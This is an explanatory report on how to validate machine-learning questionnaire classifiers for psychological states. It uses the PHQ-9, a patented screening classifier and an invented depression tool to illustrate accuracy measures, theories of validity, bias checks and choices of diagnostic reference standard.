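# How to validate a machine-learning questionnaire that classifies psychological state

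## What does a questionnaire-based classifier do, and what is claimed for it?

A questionnaire-based classifier is a computer program that takes a person's answers to questions and returns a psychological category, such as "depressed" or "not depressed". Researchers and companies have built such programs for depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The state or condition a tool is meant to measure is called its construct, and each question is called an item.

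A questionnaire-based classifier uses an algorithm to work out a scoring rule from the answers of people whose category somebody has already recorded. With an ordinary questionnaire, its developers decide beforehand how answers turn into a result. A reviewer of a classifier therefore has to check those records and how the people were chosen, because the rule can be no better than either.

### Adding up the answers

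The PHQ-9, a nine-item depression scale common in primary care, is an example of ordinary questionnaire scoring. For each item, the patient rates how often one symptom occurred over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Anyone can add the ratings by hand to get a total between 0 and 27, and a total of 10 or more counts as positive.

Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested that cut-off on 580 patients. A mental health professional interviewed each patient by telephone within 48 hours, without knowing their score. These interviews were the reference standard, the best available assessment of whether a person has the condition. The interviewers diagnosed major depression in 41 patients. A cut-off of 10 correctly identified 88% of them and correctly cleared 88% of everyone else. Lowering the cut-off to 9 identified 95% and cleared 84%, while raising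 it to 15 identified only 68% and cleared 95%. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases, and developers of a classifier face the same trade-off.

The same nine answers can also be scored with a stricter rule, modelled on the American diagnostic manual, the DSM. It requires five or more symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. This rule identified 73% of the cases and correctly ruled out 94% of the non-cases. A person chose the criteria for both rules, and a critic can dispute each one.

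### Learning the rule from labelled people

*Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Classifier* (Mellem, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a patent application from the San Francisco company BlackThorn Therapeutics, describes the machine-learning procedure in some detail. The procedure began with a public data set of 272 people's answers to 578 items from existing questionnaires on mood, impulsiveness and personality.

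The second is a label for each person, the category the algorithm has to predict. Here the labels came from standard diagnostic interviews by mental health professionals, who found 130 people healthy and diagnosed the other 142 with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Next, an algorithm fits a rule that predicts labels from answers. Mellem and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives every item a weight, adds up the weighted answers and converts the total into a probability. This is similar to ordinary scoring, such as a PHQ-9 total, which adds up the answers with equal weights.

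Finally, the developers test the rule on people whose data were not used to train it, because a flexible rule can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be useless on anyone else. Mellem and colleagues' rule put 79% of such people in the right group when it used all 578 items. They then ranked the items by weight and tried progressively longer lists of the top-ranked items. With the top 17 items, the rule put 91% in the right group.

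Accuracy rose by twelve points after the developers dropped 97% of the questions, which looks odd. With more items than people, an algorithm picks up a lot of noise, and dropping weak items removes some of it, which could explain the rise. But if all 272 people contributed to the ranking, the people held back for scoring had already helped to choose the questions, and 91% overstates the accuracy. A reviewer would want to see the ranking redone each time people are held back, using only the remaining people.

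The top item on the list was "I like to please other people as much as I can", and another of the seventeen was "I have many hobbies". Neither would appear on a list of schizophrenia symptoms. The method is attractive largely because an algorithm can find signals that no clinician thought to look for. The main hazard is that the algorithm keeps any item that separates the two groups in the data, whatever the reason for the difference.

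Developers vary this method considerably, most of all in how they obtain the labels. Brenner, Betthauser and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of Computerized Adaptive Assessment Tools*, trained a PTSD classifier on long clinical interviews with 304 US veterans. It needs at most six answers and takes about 35 seconds. *Optimizing Existing Mental Health Screening Methods in a Dementia Screening and Risk Factor App* describes an app whose developers used users' results on the PHQ-9 and a similar anxiety scale as labels, instead of interviews. They predicted those results from a handful of questions, the user's age and the user's response to a joke. Other developers mainly want a shorter questionnaire. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning-Based Method for Developing the Chinese Symptom Checklist-11 (CSCL-11)*, used 4,808 completed surveys to cut a 90-item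 symptom checklist to 11 items.

### What developers say the output means

The claims made for the seventeen-question screen also go beyond its training. The rule that Mellem and colleagues describe was fitted to separate patients from healthy people, not to identify which disorder a patient has. Yet the abstract, repeated in the European Patent Office's *Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Classifier* (2023), the official entry for the European patent, describes a tool that can "concurrently diagnose" several disorders. The American application also claims versions that distinguish one disorder from another, estimate the risk of developing one, or measure outcomes in clinical trials. The European office granted the patent in August 2023, but patent examiners assess whether an invention is new and inventive, so a grant is no evidence that the diagnoses are right.

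These are different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Hunsley and Mash (2007) argue in *Evidence-Based Assessment* that an instrument needs supporting evidence for each purpose it serves, because it may work well for one purpose but not for another.

The most modest claim is that the questionnaire can be used for screening. A screening instrument picks out people for a fuller assessment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary interview and some worry. The developers have to show how many cases it detects and how many healthy people it flags in the population it will screen, where most people will be well.

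A diagnosis also requires ruling out the alternatives. Kroenke and colleagues expect a clinician to exclude physical causes, normal bereavement and any history of mania before settling on depression, whatever the PHQ-9 total. The evidence therefore has to come from a sample with many people whose conditions resemble the one being diagnosed, and a comparison of patients with healthy volunteers includes none. The sample used for a Chinese bipolar checklist was better in this respect. *Implementing machine learning in bipolar diagnosis in China* explains that clinicians often confuse bipolar disorder with major depression, so the sample included 255 patients with major depression alongside 360 with bipolar disorder and 228 healthy people.

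Yes-or-no labels carry no direct information about severity, so Brenner and colleagues built two separate instruments from one bank of PTSD items. Their classifier picks questions near the threshold between having and not having the disorder, while their severity scale picks questions that match how ill the person seems so far and stops once the estimate is precise enough. When the classifier returns "probability 0.81", that number is confidence in a category, and a mild but typical case could well get a higher one than a severe but unusual case. To support a severity claim, developers need to show that higher scores go with other signs of being worse off, as Kroenke and colleagues did for the PHQ-9 with daily functioning, sick days and clinic visits.

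Showing that a questionnaire tracks change requires measuring the same people repeatedly. Their scores should stay stable when their psychological state does, and change when treatment works. A single round of data collection can't establish either. Answers to the item "I have many hobbies" seem unlikely to shift much over a successful course of treatment, which is a problem for a tool proposed for measuring treatment response.

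Triage means deciding who needs further testing or care, and how soon. A tool can be very inaccurate overall and still be useful for this. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a test that catches 999 of every 1,000 people with a condition and clears only 30% of those without it. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, that test would be right about 65% of the time. It would still spare nearly a third of the healthy people further testing, while missing almost nobody with the condition. A tool that is good at triage may also be bad at diagnosis. The systematic review *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* found some checkers like this, and some that did well at diagnosis and badly at triage.

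### An example tool

The rest of this report uses an invented tool as an example to make the accuracy figures easier to follow. The tool is a web page with 20 items. Its developers recruited 1,000 members of online depression groups who report a diagnosis of depression, and 1,000 paid survey panellists who report none. They labelled the first group "depressed" and the second "not depressed", trained a random forest on the answers, and now advertise the tool as 94% accurate.

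A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of simple tests on the answers. For example, if the answer to item 4 is above 2, the next test is on item 11; otherwise it is on item 7, and the tests continue until they reach a label. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of people and considers only a few randomly selected items at each fork, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest's label is the one most trees give, and the share of trees that give "depressed" serves as a score between 0 and 1. Unlike a PHQ-9 total, the result has no short explanation, because it combines hundreds of flowcharts.

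The 94% comes from cross-validation. The developers split the 2,000 people at random into ten groups of 200, trained a forest on nine of the groups, and used it to classify the tenth. They repeated this for each group, so every person was classified by a forest trained without their data. This is the usual method. Most of the 20 studies reviewed in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinical Depression* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) used it, with five or ten groups. Some developers also set aside a final test set and, according to *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025), take the result on that set as an unbiased estimate of how the model will do in the real world. It is a fair estimate only for people recruited in the same way as the training sample.

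Pooling the ten rounds gives this two-by-two table:

| | Reports a diagnosis | Reports no diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as depressed | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Tool clears | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label, here 1,880 out of 2,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, 940 of the 1,000 in the left-hand column. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, 940 of the 1,000 in the next column. Both are 94% here, but they can differ, as in the triage test above, which had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 30%.

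Positive predictive value, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, so it is the number that matters to someone who has just been flagged. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94% again, but only because the developers made half their sample "depressed". It falls as the condition becomes rarer.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck. The tool flags half the people, and half the people carry the "depressed" label, so a tool that flagged people at random would still match the label 50% of the time. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

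κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For comparison, Trelles and colleagues report a kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.39 for diagnosing major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, which measured how well repeat diagnoses of the same patients agreed. The clinicians in those trials had to judge real patients, many of them presumably borderline, while the example tool had to tell apart two groups that its developers had picked for being different. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tool beats clinicians.

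The last measure, the AUC (area under the curve), does not depend on any one cut-off. If one person is picked at random from each column, the AUC is the probability that the one with the condition has the higher score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Using only the yes-or-no verdicts, the person with the condition scores higher 88.4% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and the two tie 11.3% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.94. Using the forest's vote shares instead would break most of the ties and probably raise the AUC a little. Among the real tools, the seventeen-question screen had an AUC of 0.95, and the PTSD classifier had 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the severity scale from the same item bank. The PHQ-9, which simply adds up the answers, had 0.95 in its own sample.

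The example tool's figures are respectable and the arithmetic behind them is correct, but it is unclear from the advertisement whether the tool screens, diagnoses or measures severity. The developers interviewed nobody, so we don't know how many group members were depressed on the day they answered, or how many panellists were depressed but had never seen a doctor about it. If the members' diagnoses rested partly on a similar questionnaire, the forest may only be reproducing that questionnaire's results. Panellists are paid to answer surveys and may do so quickly and inattentively, which could account for some of the 94%. Nobody has tried the forest on patients in a waiting room, where Kroenke and colleagues found major depression in about 7%, so we don't know how many of the people it flagged there would be depressed. Adding up the 20 answers might also have worked just as well.

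## What would it mean for the output to be valid?

The advertised 94% is how often the tool's verdicts match its developers' labels, which is not the same as validity. In simple terms, a test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, but psychologists have argued for about a century over how to define that precisely. Depending on their view of validity, some reviewers will consider a high rate of successful prediction nearly sufficient, while others will want to know what produced it.

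### Prediction as the whole of validity

On one long-standing view, a test is valid for whatever it predicts. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates the appeal of this view with an employer who tests applicants by having them move blocks. The employer only wants to find good workers. If the scores pick them out, a debate about what the test "really" measures would add nothing.

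Developers of classifiers are often in the employer's position, as were the developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire from the 1940s. The MMPI's developers used a method now known as empirical keying. They gave a pool of statements to patients with a particular diagnosis and to people without one, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently, whatever those statements were about. A random forest does much the same with combinations of answers, and "I have many hobbies" got into the seventeen-question screen in a similar way. The method's advantages are that it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of mental illness, which may be wrong, and that it drops items that merely look relevant.

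A high score can be hard to interpret when a scale is built from a diagnosis, because people without that diagnosis may score high too. The MMPI's Pd scale ("psychopathic deviate") was built from hospital patients with a diagnosis of "psychopathic personality, asocial and amoral type". Cronbach and Meehl report that Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible also scored high. They invite the reader to write a single description that fits both the hunters and the actors. They add that clinicians who knew the MMPI could have guessed all of these results, but only by using some idea of the personality behind the scale, since the original diagnosis was no longer much help.

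So prediction may be enough for someone who wants to forecast a known outcome in a familiar setting. The example tool doesn't meet even this standard, because it predicts whether someone belongs to an online depression group, which can be found out without a questionnaire. Its developers would have to choose an outcome that matters, such as an interviewer's diagnosis or sick leave over the next six months, and show that the forest predicts it.

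Predicting the score on another test leaves open whether that test measures what it is meant to. *Can Machines Read our Minds?* (Burr and Cristianini, 2019) discusses a well-known study in which an algorithm learned to predict Facebook users' scores on personality and intelligence tests from their "Likes". The researchers bypassed the question of construct validity, and the algorithm predicted whatever the original tests measured, even if that was the wrong thing.

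### A place in a theory

Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity for cases where no single outcome is an adequate standard. Depression is one such case, since even a psychiatrist's judgement can be wrong. Their method starts from a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, depressed people tend to sleep badly and miss work, and many improve with treatment. Each statement gives a prediction about the test. If the predictions hold up, people have grounds for believing that the test measures the construct, but if they keep failing, the developers can't maintain that claim.

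Cronbach and Meehl work through an imaginary case in which scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations are important evidence against the ambition explanation, because a measure of ambition should have produced larger ones.

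This approach also allows a test to become more accurate than the standard its developers first checked it against. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but no longer do. A questionnaire could conceivably become a better guide to depression than the interviewers who supplied its labels, but showing this would take far more than one data set.

High agreement with the group labels can also be evidence against a test's validity. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a "coarse correspondence" between scores and group membership, because real groups overlap. If 30% of the example tool's depression-group members have recovered and 8% of the panellists have undiagnosed depression, a perfect test of current depression would match the labels of 700 members and 920 panellists, or 81% of the 2,000. A tool that scores 94% on such data must be detecting something besides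 current depression.

### The state has to cause the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The paper rejects defining validity in terms of networks and correlations.

Borsboom gives the fuller argument in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, the doctoral thesis behind the article. Psychology has no networks of relations tight enough to single out one construct. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many other things fit the description. Correlation with a construct doesn't show that a test measures it, either. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but someone who measures one hasn't measured the other. Similarly, height and weight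 correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height.

I find this the most natural reading of what a patient takes "you are depressed" to mean.

On this view, reviewers of the example tool need to find out why the two groups answer differently. Depression might be the cause, but so might having read a great deal about depression or thinking of oneself as a depressed person. A higher accuracy figure wouldn't distinguish between these causes. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to examine the processes through which the attribute affects the score. The developers could ask people to think aloud as they answer, or follow patients through treatment to see whether their answers change as the depression lifts.

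The definition's weak point is its requirement that the attribute exists. Borsboom accepts that some familiar quantities don't meet it. Researchers construct socioeconomic status, for example, from income, education and neighbourhood, and no hidden status causes all three. Depression could be similar, a name for having enough symptoms at once. If so, the tool could at best be an index of depression, and the issue would be whether its 20 items are a sensible set. The definition is also lenient in one respect, because Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing and leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics. A tool would therefore count as valid even if depression had only a faint influence on its scores.

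### Validity of an interpretation and a use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, described validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. In this unified view, content, prediction and correlations with other tests are all evidence about what a score means. Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance).

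Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, which is more contested. The best argument for this is that bad consequences sometimes reveal a bad measurement. If an employer used the example tool and it flagged far more women than men, someone would have to find out why. More of the women might be depressed, which would be a policy problem for the employer, or women might answer some items differently from equally depressed men, which would be a fault in the tool.

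Michael Kane turned the unified view into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He holds that people validate a proposed interpretation and use of scores, and that more ambitious claims need more support. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes the first step as stating the whole chain of inferences from the answers to the decision, and the second as judging whether the evidence supports each link. For the example tool, the chain might be that people understand the items and answer honestly, that a high vote share reflects current symptoms, that those symptoms come from depression and not from some other condition, that an interviewer would usually agree, and that sending the person to a doctor does more good than harm. The developers have no direct evidence for any of these inferences.

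Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) report in *The argument-based approach to validity* that the US Food and Drug Administration has built this approach into its latest guidance on measuring outcomes that matter to patients in drug development. They stress that the approach keeps the usual study designs but changes what people conclude from them, because evidence gathered in one setting doesn't automatically apply in another.

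Borsboom argues that a test can be invalid even when the interpretation of its scores is well supported. The thesis describes a mock test in which people simply write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, but the test is still worthless. That seems right as a point about the word "valid", but it doesn't change the reviewer's job much. Nobody can inspect the causal link directly, so a reviewer who accepts Borsboom's definition still has to collect the kinds of evidence that Kane would ask for. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024), in *Primacy of theory?*, also find common ground between Cronbach and Meehl's account and the causal one, since both make sound measurement depend on psychological theory. The example tool's developers therefore have to say what they think depression is. Only a narrow screening claim,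 checked on the patients the tool will screen, could rely mostly on predictive evidence.

### Do the items cover depression?

Validation usually starts with a content review. Several clinicians who did not help build the tool receive a written definition of depression and the 20 items. They rate how relevant each item is and note any symptoms that no item covers. The definition has to come first because content validity, as Cronbach and Meehl describe it, depends on defining what the test should cover and then sampling items from that range. A reviewer of the example tool could use the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 as a rough checklist.

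Reading the items doesn't show which ones a random forest uses. All nine symptoms may appear on the web page while the forest relies on only six of the items. One way to check is to shuffle the answers to a single item among the respondents and count how many classifications change. If shuffling the answers about suicidal thoughts changes almost none, the forest may be making little use of those answers. But another item could carry the same information, so closely related items also need to be shuffled together.

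The review should also include people who will answer the questionnaire. According to Hawkins and colleagues, one assumption behind any score is that respondents understand the items as the developers intended. An older person with arthritis might agree with "I feel slowed down" for reasons unrelated to mood, and a few think-aloud interviews would probably reveal this.

Defenders of empirical keying can fairly object that experts tend to throw out odd items that work. An item with no obvious link to depression can stay, but it needs to work again in a fresh sample, because it may well have been selected through some accident of who took part in the first.

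### Agreement with the right measures

If the tool measures depression, its scores should agree with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske introduced a way to test both at once in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959).

Campbell and Fiske argue that every score mixes the trait with the method. Two questionnaires can agree because both measure depression, or because some people tick extreme answers on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske therefore treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. People fill in both the example tool and the PHQ-9 about themselves, so a correlation between the two is closer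 to the reliability end than developers usually admit. Comparing the tool with an interview is a better test, although an interview still depends on what the person chooses to report.

Researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods to separate the effects of trait and method. Suppose 300 people complete the example tool and an anxiety questionnaire online, and clinicians then interview them and rate the severity of both conditions. The invented results below use the forest's vote share as the tool's score. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how closely each measure's results agree when it is repeated.

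| | Tool (depression) | Online anxiety scale | Interview: depression | Interview: anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (depression) | (0.88) | | | |
| Online anxiety scale | 0.72 | (0.86) | | |
| Interview: depression | 0.45 | 0.41 | (0.85) | |
| Interview: anxiety | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.55 | (0.83) |

The tool correlates 0.45 with interview-rated depression, which a developer could report as evidence of validity. By Campbell and Fiske's criterion, that correlation should be clearly higher than the 0.44 in the row below, which is the tool's correlation with a different condition measured by a different method. With 300 people, a difference of 0.01 could easily arise by chance.

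The tool's scores should correlate somewhat with anxiety, because depression and anxiety often occur together, and the interviewers' own ratings of the two correlate 0.55. But if the tool were linked to anxiety only through depression, its correlation with rated anxiety should be about 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.25. Allowing for error in the interview ratings raises that to roughly 0.29, still far below the observed 0.44. The simplest explanation is that the tool responds to something depression and anxiety share, such as general distress. This is likely because the developers recruited no group of people with anxiety alone, so training did little to make the forest distinguish the two conditions.

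The correlation of 0.72 between the two online questionnaires is a further warning. Campbell and Fiske would like a test to agree better with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that uses the same method. The tool falls far short of this criterion, though they found that most measures of individual differences also fail it. The gap between 0.72 and the correlations of 0.41 and 0.44 across methods suggests that the online format itself accounts for much of the agreement. Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of correlations among traits whichever method is used, and checking this would require at least a third condition.

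The interviews could be part of the cause. A clinician who has just rated someone as severely depressed may also rate their anxiety higher, a form of halo effect. Having different clinicians rate the two conditions, each without seeing the other's ratings, would help show whether this is happening.

Campbell and Fiske reprint a study by Mayo of 166 people whose peers rated their intelligence and effort. Peer-rated intelligence correlated 0.46 with both an objective measure of intelligence and an objective measure of effort. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the correlation with effort seriously undercut the correlation with intelligence.

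### Steady over days, changeable over months

Developers often report retest stability, the agreement between scores when the same people answer twice. High stability is not always a good sign. Cronbach and Meehl point out that whether it supports an interpretation depends on the theory of the construct. Burr and Cristianini distinguish traits, such as those of personality, which are fairly stable over time, from states, which tend to pass.

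Depression usually lasts for weeks or months, so the gap between the two tests matters. Over three or four days, few people's depression will change much, so the scores should hardly change either. Large changes may mean that the tool is picking up a bad night or afternoon. Over six months, many people will have recovered and others will have become depressed. If the retest correlation was still close to its three-day value, that would suggest the tool measures something more lasting, perhaps a general tendency to worry. The same result would be reassuring for a tool meant to measure a trait.

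This is a particular concern for the example tool because people can keep reporting a diagnosis long after they recover. An item such as "I have taken time off work because of my mood" would predict the tool's labels very well, but a person's answer to it wouldn't change when they recovered.

A retest correlation doesn't show whether the tool detects change. If every patient improved by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Testing sensitivity to change requires a separate study, in which clinicians interview patients before and after treatment without seeing their scores. The scores should fall in patients whom the clinicians judge to have recovered and stay about the same in the others. Comparing the two groups is essential because people often seek help when their symptoms are worst, and their scores tend to drop afterwards whatever the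 treatment does. The classifications also need checking, since a vote share that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 changes "depressed" to "not depressed" with almost no change in the person.

Scores can also improve for the wrong reason. In Cronbach and Meehl's example from education, a test is working as intended if coaching raises both scores and schoolwork, but it is a poor measure of ability if coaching raises only the scores. A therapy could likewise teach patients to describe their lives more cheerfully without making them less depressed, and a questionnaire alone would not distinguish this from a real improvement.

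Borsboom's argument about intelligence tests concerns differences between people, and he declines to say that one person's intelligence causes that person's score. For a tool that follows patients through treatment, the causal account must add the stronger claim that a change in one person's depression changes that person's answers.

### Equally ill people who answer differently

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally ill people from different groups answer it differently. By Borsboom's general principle, an item is biased if answers still depend on group membership once the construct is held fixed. A difference between groups does not by itself show bias, since one group may be more depressed.

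Analysts can't match people on depression itself, so they match them on a substitute, usually their total score on the questionnaire. If 60% of women and 35% of men with the same total agree with the item "I have cried more than usual", the odds of agreeing are 60 to 40 for the women and 35 to 65 for the men, so the women's odds are about 2.8 times the men's. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test for DIF, makes this comparison at each level of the total score and combines the results into one odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no overall difference.

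Logistic regression can find subtler differences in how groups answer an item. The analyst predicts the answer from the total score, then adds the person's group to the model, then adds the product of group and score. If adding the group improves the prediction, one group agrees with the item more readily than the other at the same level of illness. If adding the product improves it further, the size of that gap depends on how ill people are, so the item may be a good sign of depression in one group but a poor one in the other.

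Both methods are weakened by matching people on a total score that includes the suspect items. Analysts usually remove those items and match people again. If most items were biased in the same direction, even that would fail, and matching people on interview-rated severity would be safer.

Empirical keying can favour a biased item. Suppose that 80% of the example tool's depression-group members are women, compared with half of the panellists, and that 60% of all women and 35% of all men agree with the crying item, whether or not they are depressed. Then 55% of the group members would agree with it, but only 47.5% of the panellists. The item would help to predict the label despite being unrelated to depression, and the forest could use it even if sex were not one of its inputs. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the tool's final verdicts flag the same share of men and women whom interviewers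 rate as equally depressed.

### Psychometric tests of machine-learning scores

Developers of machine-learning measures rarely run this whole set of tests. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues reviewed programs that score psychological constructs from written text and found that most studies report little beyond how well the program predicts labels that people assigned. They argue that researchers would never publish a rating scale on that basis, and use an existing term, "psychometric bias", for this double standard. Their own studies try a broader approach. In one, they sort thousands of crisis-counselling conversations and Reddit posts by mental health issue, and introduce a way to measure whether a program picks up the full range of ways people express a construct. In the other, they test how well 49 known risk factors for suicide predict which people in crisis conversations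 are at imminent risk.

A questionnaire-based classifier needs its own validity evidence, even if its developers start from a scale that psychologists have already validated, as many do. The existing evidence concerns the scale's ordinary score. A random forest trained on the same answers produces a new score, which can depend heavily on some items and not at all on others.

Low and colleagues also describe a program by Cohen and colleagues that detects paranoia in text and has been through several of these tests. Its scores were stable on retest, rose with clinicians' ratings of paranoia, and correlated negatively with measures of anxiety and depression. The first two results are encouraging. The negative correlations suggest that the program isn't just measuring distress, but paranoid people are often anxious too, so a weak positive correlation would have been less surprising. The sample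 may have mixed patients with very different diagnoses, and a reviewer would want to know whether it did before counting the result in the program's favour.

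## Which clinical assessment should the classifier be compared with?

Depression has no blood test, so a reviewer has to check a classifier against a clinician's judgement, another questionnaire or the person's own account. These reference standards differ greatly in cost and quality, and the same classifier can look good against one and mediocre against another.

For deciding whether someone is depressed now, a reasonable ranking from best to worst is:

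| Rank | Reference standard | What settles the diagnosis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-estimate diagnosis | Several clinicians, using all the evidence | Slow and expensive |
| 2 | Semi-structured interview (SCID-5) | One trained clinician | Clinicians disagree |
| 3 | Fully structured interview (CIDI, or the shorter MINI) | Answers to a fixed script | No follow-up of unclear answers |
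| 4 | Screening instrument (PHQ-9, GAD-7) | A cut-off on a total score | Flags many people without the disorder |
| 5 | Self-reported diagnosis | An unknown clinician at an unknown date | Often out of date |

### The person's own word

The example tool's developers used the cheapest reference, which can't separate current depression from past depression. No one can check how the group members' doctors reached their diagnoses, either. Trelles and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of 81% for unaided clinical judgement of depression in primary care. At that sensitivity, about half of depressed patients would go undiagnosed and could truthfully join the tool's "not depressed" group.

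Researchers who study the PHQ-9 usually set a higher standard. For example, the review *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?* included only studies that diagnosed participants using a standardised interview.

### Another questionnaire

A screening instrument at least measures current symptoms. The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale, both cover the past two weeks and use the same answer format. But close agreement with the PHQ-9 would show only that the example tool identifies similar people, not that they have major depression.

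In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled individual data on 9,242 people from 44 studies in which everyone had both a PHQ-9 score and a SCID diagnostic interview. Counting everyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed gave a prevalence of 24.6%, compared with 12.1% from the SCID. The relative gap was widest in studies where the SCID found depression in under 10% of people. In those studies, the PHQ-9 figure was on average 3.8 times as high.

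Screening cut-offs are deliberately low so that few cases are missed. Questionnaires also leave out parts of a diagnostic interview, such as checking whether a physical illness explains the symptoms. Levis and colleagues compare counting every positive screen as a case to counting every positive mammogram as breast cancer.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A cut-off of 14 matched the SCID almost exactly on average but poorly in individual studies, and its estimate in a new study could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points too low to 15 too high. The scale for new mothers has the same weakness. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* found that 22.2% scored above the common cut-off of 10, while the SCID classified 9.0% as depressed.

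Two methods can give similar totals but identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the questionnaire with a fully structured interview in a German population survey of 4,483 adults. The stricter PHQ-9 rule classified 2.7% as currently depressed, and the interview classified 3.9%. Only 1.5% were positive on both (kappa 0.43), so more than half of the people with an interview diagnosis were negative on the questionnaire.

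Many developers still use questionnaires as the reference. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, by Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, reviewed chatbots and other language-based programs in October 2026. It reports 18 studies, but its table lists 19. Ten of the 19 used self-report questionnaires as the reference, six of them the PHQ-9. Only one, a study of schizophrenia, used a standard diagnostic interview. Three used a clinical diagnosis made by an unspecified method, and the other five used invented case vignettes or another reference that wasn't a diagnosis of a patient.

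Morales Gil and colleagues nevertheless describe the reference standards as appropriate, which is too generous for a claim about diagnosis. In one of the studies, ChatGPT-4 generated its own versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and the researchers compared them with the originals in 200 people, finding AUCs of 0.96 and 0.86. A paraphrase of the PHQ-9 ought to agree with the PHQ-9, so the result is very little evidence that the new version detects depression.

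A developer can use the SCID-5 without interviewing everyone in a large sample. *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)* reports that the interview takes 45 to 90 minutes, so interviewing all 2,000 people in the example tool's sample would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. Interviewing a random 300 of them would take 225 to 450 hours, which is reasonable for a product that tells people they are depressed.

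### Scripted interviews and clinical ones

The Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) is fully structured. The interviewer, who needs no clinical training, reads every question as written, and fixed rules turn the answers into a diagnosis. If a mother with a newborn says she has been exhausted for two weeks, the interviewer can't depart from the script to find out whether caring for the baby fully explains it.

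The SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM) is semi-structured, despite its name. The clinician starts from standard questions but can add others, and then judges whether each symptom is present. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) report the usual view that scripted interviews may be more reliable but less valid. Scripted interviews aren't always reliable, though. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took a scripted interview derived from the CIDI twice, about nine days apart. Agreement between the two interviews (kappa) was 0.90 for PTSD but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

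The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a short scripted interview. *Incidence and predictors of neuropsychiatric manifestations following a traumatic brain injury*, a study protocol, gives its median length as 15 minutes. Its developers designed it to be overinclusive, so a MINI diagnosis should be given less weight than a SCID diagnosis. The MINI is hard to rank against the CIDI because the two produce different kinds of errors.

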